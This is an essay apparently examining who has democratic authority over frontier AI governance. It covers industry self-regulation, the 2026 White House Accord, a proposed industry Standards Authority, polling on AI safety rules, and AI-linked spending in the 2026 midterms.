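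The comparison with newspapers fails when people can't choose whether to use a company's product. A job applicant doesn't choose the software that an employer uses to sort applications, and someone claiming benefits can't take the claim to a rival welfare office. How far a company rules people depends largely on how easily they can avoid its products. Court-like procedures don't change this. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and gives reasons. Abiri points out that such a board may justify how Meta moderates speech, but not why Meta should have so much power over it.

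Elected governments can always step in, and the June order shows that they can do so overnight. But the companies influence whether a government wants to. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary by 李 of reporting by The Information, describes a draft White House order that would have created a joint public and private regulator. The draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Companies and their investors also spend heavily on elections.

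Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the several years Congress can take to pass a law, AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If he is right, voters' ability to regulate later is a poor defence of what his company does now.

### Better decisions and more democratic ones

Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, accept that companies could still help governments make good rules, but deny that this would make the rules more democratic. They distinguish a *democratic agent*, which makes decisions for people who have authorised it to do so, from an *agent of democracy*, which only strengthens democratic values such as transparency and accountability. Authorisation can be direct, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or delegated, as when national governments appoint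 European commissioners. A company that publishes its safety tests may be an agent of democracy, but it represents only itself, even if it passes on the public's worries accurately.

Erman and Furendal also object to judging AI governance only by whether it prevents bad outcomes, because this ignores who set the agenda. A panel of company scientists might find an excellent way to release a very powerful model safely without asking whether people want the model.

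The same applies to safety advocates, who also represent nobody by default. Erman and Furendal are more hopeful about organisations with moral authority, and mention the International Committee of the Red Cross, which monitors compliance with humanitarian law. But the Red Cross can do this because governments gave it the job in the Geneva Conventions. An equally admirable charity without a treaty wouldn't have the same standing. Governments can also delegate narrow tasks to businesses, as they do when they let private garages inspect cars. In these cases, legitimacy comes mostly from the delegation and the government's power to revoke it, and a safety institute or a company could receive authority on the same terms.

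In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. He thinks the demand rests on weak grounds because it doesn't respond to any real need for legitimation, and that it duplicates institutions societies already have. Participation takes time and money, which can itself lead to injustice, and participants may overlook important moral problems. He also doesn't think wider participation is the right remedy for the injustices that motivate calls for it. He would rather make the agencies and officials who already carry out collective decisions more democratic.

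Himmelreich is convincing about most decisions in AI development. A public vote on how a chatbot should format its tables, for example, would waste people's time. But his argument depends on public institutions that do their job. A company can reasonably refer its critics to the regulator if the government has such institutions. If the government has decided to let the industry police itself, his argument supports building a regulator rather than leaving matters to the company.

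Other theorists want people to be able to challenge decisions, whether or not they helped to make them. Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that this matters because people disagree about what the public interest in AI is, so any decision about it may need correcting. They identify three requirements. People must be able to organise, because a single user can't take on a large company. Powers must be separate, so that those who make a rule don't also judge complaints about it. And critics need independent information, because otherwise they know only what the company tells them. People who have no formal way to challenge a decision find informal ways, like the activists in San Francisco who put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars.

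Safety advocates have a stronger case that they improve the system if they argue that they make companies' decisions easier to contest. They bring organisation and technical knowledge to a dispute in which the companies would otherwise have most of both. But they can't provide a court or regulator that the companies have to answer to, and they must be open to challenge themselves. The RAND researcher who asked people to keep his licensing plan off the public internet made it harder for opponents to contest. Being allowed to challenge a decision is also much less than having authorised it. Companies that run public consultations, for example, can usually choose the questions and ignore the answers.

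### What executives say about democracy

Amodei openly admits that nobody elected him, and he writes in his September 2026 essay that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Lovely (2026) collects several statements that show how Amodei imagines this. In February he suggested that representative governments could have input into Claude's constitution, though he wouldn't do it yet because legislatures are so slow. When a CBS interviewer asked in September whether he would give the technology to the government, he said he would give it to "the right combination of governments". He then backed away from handing it over and spoke of "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance", which would take years to set up.

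Amodei reasonably worries that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. But somebody has to decide which combination of governments is the right one. If Amodei does, he is choosing the governments that should be authorising him, and admitting that he has no mandate does not give him one.

Lovely thinks the trouble starts earlier, because a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build AI that can replace human workers, and "no one voted for this". An obvious answer is that nobody voted for the car or the internet either, and free societies generally let people invent things and regulate them afterwards. Lovely's comparison, though, is with an entrepreneur who builds the first nuclear weapon and is merely open to governments having a say in its use. Amodei can't easily dismiss this, since he compares AI's likely effect on policy to the effect of nuclear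 weapons on geopolitics in his June essay.

Lovely goes too far, though, in saying that Amodei would apparently never accept a fully subordinate position to any government. Anthropic complied with the Commerce Department's order in June, and even shut off customers the order didn't cover.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei's September essay proposes slowing the improvement of AI models in three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have, so the evaluators can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast they advance. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

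Nobody needed to authorise the first step, because a company may let inspectors into its own offices. It can also remove them. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. He's right about the difference. An evaluator without legal powers can usefully tell the public that something is wrong, but can't make the company fix it.

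An executive may slow down one company, since nobody has a right to Anthropic's next model. But rivals who agree to slow down together restrict what everybody can buy, which is one reason competition law exists. Amodei accepts that some industry-wide limits would need government support. If he is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, a one-year delay would lead to many deaths, though it might also prevent even more. Executives' decisions to speed up or slow down affect people in the same way, so it's odd to object to their lack of a mandate in only one of those cases.

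In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks who should set the pace of frontier AI development if the industry shouldn't. Landemore would give the job to a citizens' assembly independent of companies and national governments, while the White House gave much of it back to the companies.

### The Accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Earlier that month, Austin recounts, Trump had threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against the companies if they tried to slow AI down. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent outside auditor to assess them, and a committee of each company's board to review the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'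 AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord also states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

Trump compared the Accord to a constitution and stressed that he had "signed it as president", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. His signature gives it some democratic authorisation, which is more than most company promises have. But the Speaker of the House only attended the meeting, and Congress passed nothing. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but ordinary people can't enforce it. The public also can't be sure that the companies and the president agree about what they signed. Basu reports that David Sacks, who was again advising Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting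 responsibility", while Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

The Accord also lets the companies meet regularly to set safety standards. The companies had worried about competition law, and Austin thinks this provision looks like a soft waiver of it. If it is one, it's shaky, because a president's signature doesn't repeal a statute, and state attorneys general and private parties can bring competition cases too. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, attended the signing ceremony and publicly revealed the next morning that his agency was already investigating several of the signatories.

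Days later Trump appointed Ferguson to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that manages the government's relations with the same companies. Voters elected the president who created the Force, and he can change its members or abolish it, so it has clearer authorisation than anything the companies have set up for themselves. But it can also influence companies without anyone noticing. Austin points out that the administration can approve cooperation it likes and threaten to prosecute cooperation it doesn't. Companies may therefore do what officials want before officials have made any rule that a court or a voter could examine.

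### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also building a regulator of their own. The idea goes back to July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body in place of a new federal agency, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界. The companies originally wanted the government to take part. After the draft order stalled, the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves first, and they decided to go ahead without government oversight. They hope to launch the Standards Authority by early 2027.

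The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set rules for testing and incident reporting and decide who is qualified to audit a company. It would be modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

FINRA is private, but its authority traces back to voters. Congress passed the laws that allow such bodies, and most brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules, can overturn its penalties and can step in if it behaves badly. Congress can step in if the SEC behaves badly. The Standards Authority would have no agency above it, as Austin observes, and its founders haven't set out what it could do to a company that ignored it. They could presumably also change or close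 it at any time.

The private body's founders are still discussing whether it should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, though some members of the working group doubt it has the resources to do all of it. Congress could give the center more money, which would keep the testing with people who answer to an elected government. Voters couldn't hold a better-funded private body to account in the same way. Industry tests are better than no tests if those are the only options, but they aren't democratic just because officials said they didn't mind.

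### Control of Anthropic

The companies' internal rules matter more when outside controls are this weak. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has an unusual arrangement in which the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board.

There is a decent argument for letting trustees who own no shares choose most of an AI company's board. Ordinary shareholders might push the company to release a profitable model before it was safe, and these trustees have less reason to. Shareholder voting isn't democracy anyway, because someone with a million shares gets a million votes. So the public loses little when shareholders can't choose most of the board.

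Anthropic's trust doesn't give the public any control over the company. The founders and their investors authorised the arrangement, and a citizen who thinks Anthropic is taking unacceptable risks can't remove a trustee or a director. Rob Reich's worry that foundations answer to neither voters nor customers partly applies here, although Anthropic can lose customers. The trust may well produce better decisions than a normal board would, but a government would have to regulate the company to make those decisions answerable to the public.

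### Advocates and companies with the same people

Advocates and the people at AI companies are often the same people, although the comparison treats them as separate. In his June essay, Amodei refers to "many safety advocates (including Anthropic)", which puts one of the industry's largest companies on both sides of the comparison. Anthropic has also given millions to a safety group and received investment from the safety movement's main donor.

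The founders' list of candidates for jobs at the Standards Authority shows the same mixture. It includes two possible scientific advisers: Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises the government's testing center. Sriram Krishnan, who left his job as a White House AI adviser in June, is a candidate for a senior post. The founders hadn't yet approached everyone on the list, so it shows only whom they were considering.

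If one small group supplies the company's safety staff, the outside evaluators, the campaigners and the government's advisers, an official who consults all four may hear the same opinion from each. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends advocates as a check on companies. It would be worst on questions that hardly anyone in the group asks, such as whether the whole project is worth the risk.

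Still, people who know each other can disagree. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Anthropic have funded opposing political groups, and many employees have asked for a slowdown that their employers may not want. Some overlap is also hard to avoid, because people learn how frontier models work mostly by working on them. The public should trust an evaluator's good report less if the company could respond to a bad one by ending the evaluator's access or withdrawing a job offer.

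### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

Critics of both groups say that the companies want safety rules in order to keep out competitors. If complying with a rule costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.25% of its revenue on compliance, while a challenger with $100 million spends half. The leading company might gladly support such a rule and provide money and staff to sincere people who support it for other reasons.

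*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of several ways dominant firms use the state. Such firms may push for rules that challengers can't afford, but they also push for subsidies and for the removal of rules. The paper also lists safety and regulation among five "decoys", topics that distract critics from the money and power behind AI. This claim is harder to test, because if both praise and criticism of AI help the companies, it's difficult to say what evidence would count against it.

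The charge has some support in the details of the Standards Authority, which would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, are not expected to face the first round, but the standards could cover them later. Some people in the industry worry that the rules will then shut out rivals who had no part in writing them.

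Safety advocates have several good replies. A spending threshold can remove most of the disproportionate burden on small companies. If the $50 million rule applies only to companies that spend at least $1 billion a year on training models, it never costs more than 5% of a covered company's training budget, and smaller challengers pay nothing. Large companies are also divided. Meta and Nvidia opposed a new regulator, which would be strange if safety rules reliably protected incumbents. A rule can also be right even if it helps incumbents, just as strict safety checks on new airlines may benefit both established airlines and passengers.

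These replies work better for laws than for industry standards. A challenger can object to a law's threshold at a legislative hearing or appeal to a court. The founders of the Standards Authority would set the threshold that separates them from their competitors, and no higher authority would review it.

Motives are harder to settle. In his summary of the dispute, Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. "Cannot" seems too strong, since a careful company has a commercial reason to fear that a careless rival will cause a disaster and discredit the whole industry. Amodei also wants a slowdown that lets companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which may be either a practical way to get rivals to agree or a sign of the self-interest his critics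 suspect. Altman said that OpenAI would put off its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Outsiders can't verify either man's motives, but they can check whether a proposed rule would burden the company that proposes it, and whether a competitor could challenge the rule before a decision-maker the company doesn't pay.

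## Whether polls and elections give a mandate on AI

Nobody elected the AI companies or the advocates who want to restrain them, but the advocates can point to polls. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) reported that American voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards for advanced AI to every alternative offered. Five months later, the country elected a new Congress after a campaign in which many candidates from both parties attacked the expansion of AI. If the polls or the election gave a mandate for stricter rules, it would matter much less that nobody elected the advocates, because they would only be asking officials to do what the public had already told those officials to do.

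### What a mandate requires

Someone who claims a public mandate for, say, compulsory testing of frontier models needs to show four things:

1. A majority prefers the policy to the realistic alternatives.
2. The preference is for this policy, rather than for the party or candidate that proposed it.
3. People formed the preference with some understanding of what the policy does and what it costs.
4. They expressed it through a procedure that authorises officials to act.

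Most laws probably fail at least one of these conditions and still bind people. The conditions matter when someone says the public asked for a policy.

The third condition shouldn't be very demanding. People can vote on whether to build a bridge without being able to design one, as long as they know roughly where it will go and what the toll will be.

Polls can't authorise anything because they fail the fourth condition. The pollster chooses the question, most people never get a chance to answer it, and those who do have no reason to think their answers will have any effect, whereas voters in an election know beforehand what the result will do. A good poll can still represent the public better than an election in which half the adults stay home, and it can be excellent evidence that the first two conditions hold.

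### The polls of 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,202 American adults between 24 and 27 September 2026 for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). 86% supported requiring AI developers "to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

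Other pollsters got broadly similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults run in the same week by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. It found that 64% of adults, and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, while 8% of adults said too slowly. A Wall Street Journal poll in 2026 found 57% support for immediate federal regulation and 63% support for a pause in AI development and data center construction. In a Fox News poll in May, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

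Some of the other polls come from organisations that want a particular answer. The AI Policy Institute favors stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause since 2023, found that just under two-thirds of adults favored an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Such sponsors have a reason to choose helpful questions and publish the helpful answers, though this doesn't make their numbers false. The majority for some kind of regulation is believable mostly because a university, a news agency and a television network with a conservative audience all found it too.

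### Answers that aren't settled opinions

People often answer questions they have never thought about. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin tosses. Converse concluded that many of them had no real opinion and were making one up on the spot. Christopher Achen later blamed much of the instability on vague questions instead, but vague questions also make it hard to find a mandate in the answers.

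When people with no view on a question answer it anyway, a poll can find majority support that doesn't exist among people who do have a view. Suppose that 40% of people have a settled view on an AI rule and split evenly over it. The other 60% have no view, but four in five of them say yes because the rule sounds sensible. The pollster will report 68% support (half of 40%, plus 80% of 60%).

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults in February and March whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI. Of these, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% weren't sure. But a polling memo from the consumer group Public Citizen (2026), which argues against stopping states from regulating AI, reports that voters trust the states over the federal government by more than three to one. The two results don't strictly contradict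 each other, since people could trust the states more and still want the federal government to lead. But a legislator could cite the first to justify overriding state AI laws and the second to justify leaving them alone.

General worry about AI is much steadier. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of people expected AI to do them more harm than good, little changed from March. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* likewise reports that broad views of AI held steady over several months, while opposition to new data centers nearby rose 12 points to 61%. If people were answering at random, the 53% figure could still be stable, but so many different questions about risk would be unlikely to come out the same way. Americans do seem to be uneasy about AI and to want someone to do something about it, but they are much less sure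 who should act or what should be done.

### Wording, bundles and missing costs

The wording of a poll question can change the result by much more than Quinnipiac's margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the argument that data centers bring growth, jobs and an edge over China. A reply that accepted more data centers but called for protecting consumers and making tech companies pay their fair share scored net +44. One that called for action to "slow or stop the rampant construction" scored net +4. The replies propose different things, but a headline writer could describe either result as voters rejecting the industry's case.

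Poll results also depend on whether people can decline to take a side. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that, according to the article, advises leading AI labs. The poll found 49% in favor of a moratorium on new data centers, 16% against, 27% neither for nor against, and 8% who didn't know. If the last two groups had been forced to choose and had split like everyone else, support would have been 75%, and news reports could have described the same public opinion as "three in four" in favor instead of "fewer than half".

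In the same poll, only 34% opposed a data center near their home. Quinnipiac found 65% opposed to one in their community in March and 72% in September. Most of the gap probably comes from how the pollsters asked the question and whom they reached, since opposition is unlikely to have halved by June and then doubled by the autumn.

Bundled questions ask about two policies at once. The Wall Street Journal's 63% covers a pause in AI development and a pause in data center construction. Suppose 45% of people want to pause only data centers, 18% want to pause only AI development, and everyone says yes to a question that includes something they like. The pollster will find 63% support for pausing both, though nobody wants both. A poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress had a similar problem. It tested a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced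 AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and would also ban superintelligence completely. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of voters backed the bill, but some of them may have wanted the regulator and had no opinion about superintelligence.

Support for a pause can shrink when people hear about an alternative. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report from October in which 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% preferred a pause. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide moratoriums also softened when companies committed to paying the related electricity costs and reducing the damage to the local environment. Some of the apparent opposition to AI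 in these polls is probably about electricity bills.

The Quinnipiac question is better than most because it includes a drawback. But it doesn't specify how large the drawback would be, and someone who would accept a three-month delay might not accept a ten-year one. In the same poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) points out that nobody knows how those people would rank that goal against safety.

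When Fox News made voters choose nine months earlier, eight in ten preferred a careful approach to AI and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara (2025), *Voters say go slow on AI development*). This is good evidence that a majority still favors caution when faced with at least one trade-off. The AI Policy Institute's 1,007 likely voters also had to choose between policies, and mandatory standards won every time. But the institute mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks before asking one question about testing models (AI Policy Institute (2026), full questionnaire). Support would probably have been lower if it had mentioned delayed cancer drugs instead.

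### Whom people trust to make the rules

Many people distrust both the AI companies and the political parties that might write the rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% said the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, but 39% said neither could do a good job. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults. Asked who should have the final say if the government and the companies disagreed about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% weren't sure.

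Government bodies get more support in polls when they don't sound partisan. In a poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026)). That may partly be because hardly anyone opposes bipartisanship. The president would appoint the head of a real agency, so voters might see it as more partisan than the one in the poll.

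People in these surveys generally view experts favourably. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked above the companies. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites another survey in which people trusted independent experts on AI more than the federal government or the industry.

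This gives safety researchers only a weak mandate. The surveys don't name the independent experts, so respondents can imagine whichever ones they like. Someone who pictures a professor with no stake in the matter might feel differently about a researcher whose grant comes from an early investor in Anthropic. Most of Gallup's respondents also wanted experts to test the systems, which is a smaller job than deciding how much risk everyone should accept. And 53% were happy for the companies to work out shared rules, almost as many as the 54% who wanted the government to write the rules.

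### What an election can show

Elections satisfy the fourth condition, because they authorise people to act, but they usually fail the second. The classic argument that they fail it is the political scientist Robert Dahl's *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990). Dahl begins with election night in 1980, when George Bush, the incoming vice president, announced that Ronald Reagan had a mandate for peace, freedom and prosperity, among other things. Reagan had won just under 51% of the vote. Dahl accepts that winning gives a president the legal powers of the office. But a ballot records only which candidate someone chose, and every candidate has dozens of policies, so counting ballots can't show which policies voters wanted.

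A winner can even be on the unpopular side of every issue. Suppose five voters choose between Smith and Jones. Each cares equally about AI, taxes and immigration, and votes for the candidate they agree with on more issues.

| Voter | Prefers on AI | Prefers on taxes | Prefers on immigration | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smith | Smith | Jones | Smith |
| 2 | Smith | Jones | Smith | Smith |
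| 3 | Jones | Smith | Smith | Smith |
| 4 | Jones | Jones | Jones | Jones |
| 5 | Jones | Jones | Jones | Jones |

Suppose Smith beats Jones by three votes to two, although three of the five voters prefer Jones on AI, three prefer Jones on taxes and three prefer Jones on immigration. This is called Ostrogorski's paradox. Smith would be wrong to claim a mandate on any of the three issues.

The 2026 race for governor of Pennsylvania is an example of this. In a poll for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and its partners that August, 56% approved of Governor Josh Shapiro, but only 24% approved of how he was handling data centers, so many people could vote for him while disliking his record on that issue. Both candidates had also backed away from their earlier support for data centers, and Shapiro's opponent was calling for a temporary pause on all of them. The result couldn't show whether voters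 preferred caution, because neither candidate offered the opposite. Voters still had influence, since both candidates seem to have changed their positions because of what they thought the public wanted.

### AI money in the midterms

The midterms of November 2026 looked like a better test, because both sides of the AI dispute spent heavily on them. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two main networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

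The most widely seen figure for election spending, $250 million, comes from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) and covers both industries. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that about $170 million of it was cryptocurrency money. Stan gives the AI total as $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The competitive races that White lists as defeats for the two industries add up to about $69 million in losses for crypto and about $7 million for AI. Crypto groups spent $64 million on a single race, failing to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate for Ohio, and that result is not evidence about AI.

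Most of the AI money went into the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $50.7 million in primary spending by the two main networks, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. By Stan's slightly higher count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost the year's most expensive fight, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and broadly agreed with Public First, so the industry's donors did not defeat Bores's position by defeating him.

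The larger sums of AI money in competitive general-election races went as follows. White reports all the amounts except the $4.8 million for South Carolina, which Stan reports.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican), mostly from groups linked to Leading the Future | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican), from the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) |
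| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | Troy Jackson (Democrat) |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary, from the Public First network | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (Democrat) |
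| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), from the Public First network | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |

Andrews, who won in South Carolina, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

### Why the AI groups' candidates lost

One explanation is that voters were punishing the industry. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data centers and AI systems "that no one asked for". Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

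A swing towards the Democrats would also explain these results, even if AI had no effect on them. Democrats won eleven of the twelve competitive races for which White had results and in which AI or crypto groups had spent money. In the other, in Nebraska, a Republican senator beat an independent. Republicans lost in South Carolina with Leading the Future's help, in Alabama with Public First's help, and in Texas with only crypto money. If a Republican was likely to lose whoever paid for the ads, these defeats are very weak evidence of what voters thought of the ads.

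Some candidates may have been better than others. When several candidates beat crypto money in the spring primaries, White wasn't sure whether voters were rejecting tech spending or the groups had picked strong opponents. She thinks November gave a clearer answer, but it's hard to see why, since the party swing that month is another possible explanation. It would be better to compare Graham's result with those of other Republicans in South Carolina. If they all ran about as far behind their usual vote as she did, the AI money and the nickname probably made little difference.

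The choice of races makes win rates even less informative. Fairshake, the main crypto network, boasted that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races (about 92%). White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. Sledge calculates that, by late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, so there were few cases to learn from. Groups may also give more to a candidate because that candidate is in trouble.

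OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was gloomier than Fairshake. He said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, even though OpenAI's president is one of Leading the Future's biggest donors. But the success or failure of political spending doesn't prove that voters chose or rejected the donors' policy.

The votes that came closest to a mandate were on ballot measures, not candidates. On the same night, according to Stan, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures. Each measure put one issue to voters through an official procedure, and people have a fair idea of what a data center would do to their own town. Any that were binding probably meet all four conditions, although measures like these are more likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. The mandate also covers only what was on the ballot, so a town's vote to refuse a data center because of the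 noise isn't a vote to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

### What the advocates can claim

Most Americans say in polls that they want compulsory safety standards for AI. This contradicts critics who sometimes describe AI safety as the hobby of a few rich eccentrics and say the public doesn't want it, at least on the second point. When advocates ask Congress for these standards, the officials who refuse therefore bear at least part of the burden of explanation. If 86% of Americans opposed the standards, the advocates would need to explain why anyone should override the public.

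Advocates can't claim much more than that. "Independent safety standards" could mean a federal licence, a government institute like Britain's, or the companies' own Standards Authority, whose founders could also cite the 86%. The Quinnipiac poll gives only limited support to campaigners who want to halt frontier AI. Although 77% of respondents wanted companies to stop or slow down, 47 of those 77 points came from people who chose slowing down when they could have chosen stopping. The polls also count mild and strong preferences equally, and they record what people think before anyone has explained the arguments to them.

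Agreeing with the public doesn't give anyone the authority to set policy either. If most people on a street want a broken streetlight fixed, a neighbor who complains to the council is speaking for a majority, but isn't entitled to choose the contractor and bill everyone. The Horizon fellows, the foundations that pay for safety research and the executives who call for a slowdown are in that neighbor's position at best.

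A party could get much closer to a mandate by campaigning on one specific AI rule, and explaining its downsides, against an opponent who promised to block it. But the party would still have to win mostly because of that rule, which would be hard to show when voters also care about the economy, immigration and other issues.

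## Mobilised minorities and the weight of strong feeling

Polls and elections give the same weight to someone who worries a great deal about AI as to someone who has barely thought about it. Campaigners often think this is unfair to the people who care most, and they march, write letters and collect signatures partly to make up for it. Some also think that enough support of this kind authorises officials to act. The campaign group Ekō promises in its online petition, *Say No To Reckless AI*, that one million signatures will give it "a powerful public mandate".

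### The intensity problem

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl asked whether majority rule makes sense when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. If most people badly want something and a few mildly object, hardly anyone thinks the few should win. If both sides feel equally strongly, the conflict may be bitter, but a majority vote is at least a fair way to settle it. The hard case is when a majority that barely cares opposes a large minority that cares enormously. Dahl doubted that any constitutional rule could solve this problem. The United States Senate, for example, gives extra power to people in small states whether or not they feel strongly about a bill.

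*The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) describes two couples deciding whether to spend the evening playing bridge, going to the cinema, listening to chamber music or chatting. Three of them have only mild preferences. The fourth, Mr. Smith, is exhausted, has listened to chamber music all afternoon and badly wants to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey observe that some theorists find this case easy and would let Mr. Smith have his way even if the other three all preferred the same alternative, because the others don't much mind and a quarrel would be worse.

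Most people would probably agree about Mr. Smith. But his friends can see that he is tired, and they would stop believing him if he claimed to be exhausted every week. A government can't judge the feelings of millions of strangers this way. If officials gave two votes to anyone who cared enormously about AI, many people would exaggerate how much they cared. Anyone who wants strong feelings to count therefore needs a sign of them that is hard to fake.

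### Why candidates side with intense minorities

Every vote counts equally, but candidates already give extra weight to voters with strong feelings. The political scientist Seth Hill explains why in *Frustrated Majorities* (2022). Someone who mildly favours fast AI development will probably vote on the economy, or on which candidate seems more honest, so promising fast development wins few votes from people like them. Someone who is terrified of AI may vote on that issue alone. Because candidates can be surer of winning voters who feel strongly, they sometimes get more votes by siding with a minority.

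Suppose that 700 of 1,000 voters mildly favour fast development and 300 strongly oppose it. Half of the opponents would choose a candidate based on this issue, but only a tenth of the supporters would. A candidate who sides with the opponents therefore gains 150 votes and loses 70. Both candidates in a two-way race have this reason to oppose fast development, so the 70% of voters who favour it may have no candidate who agrees with them.

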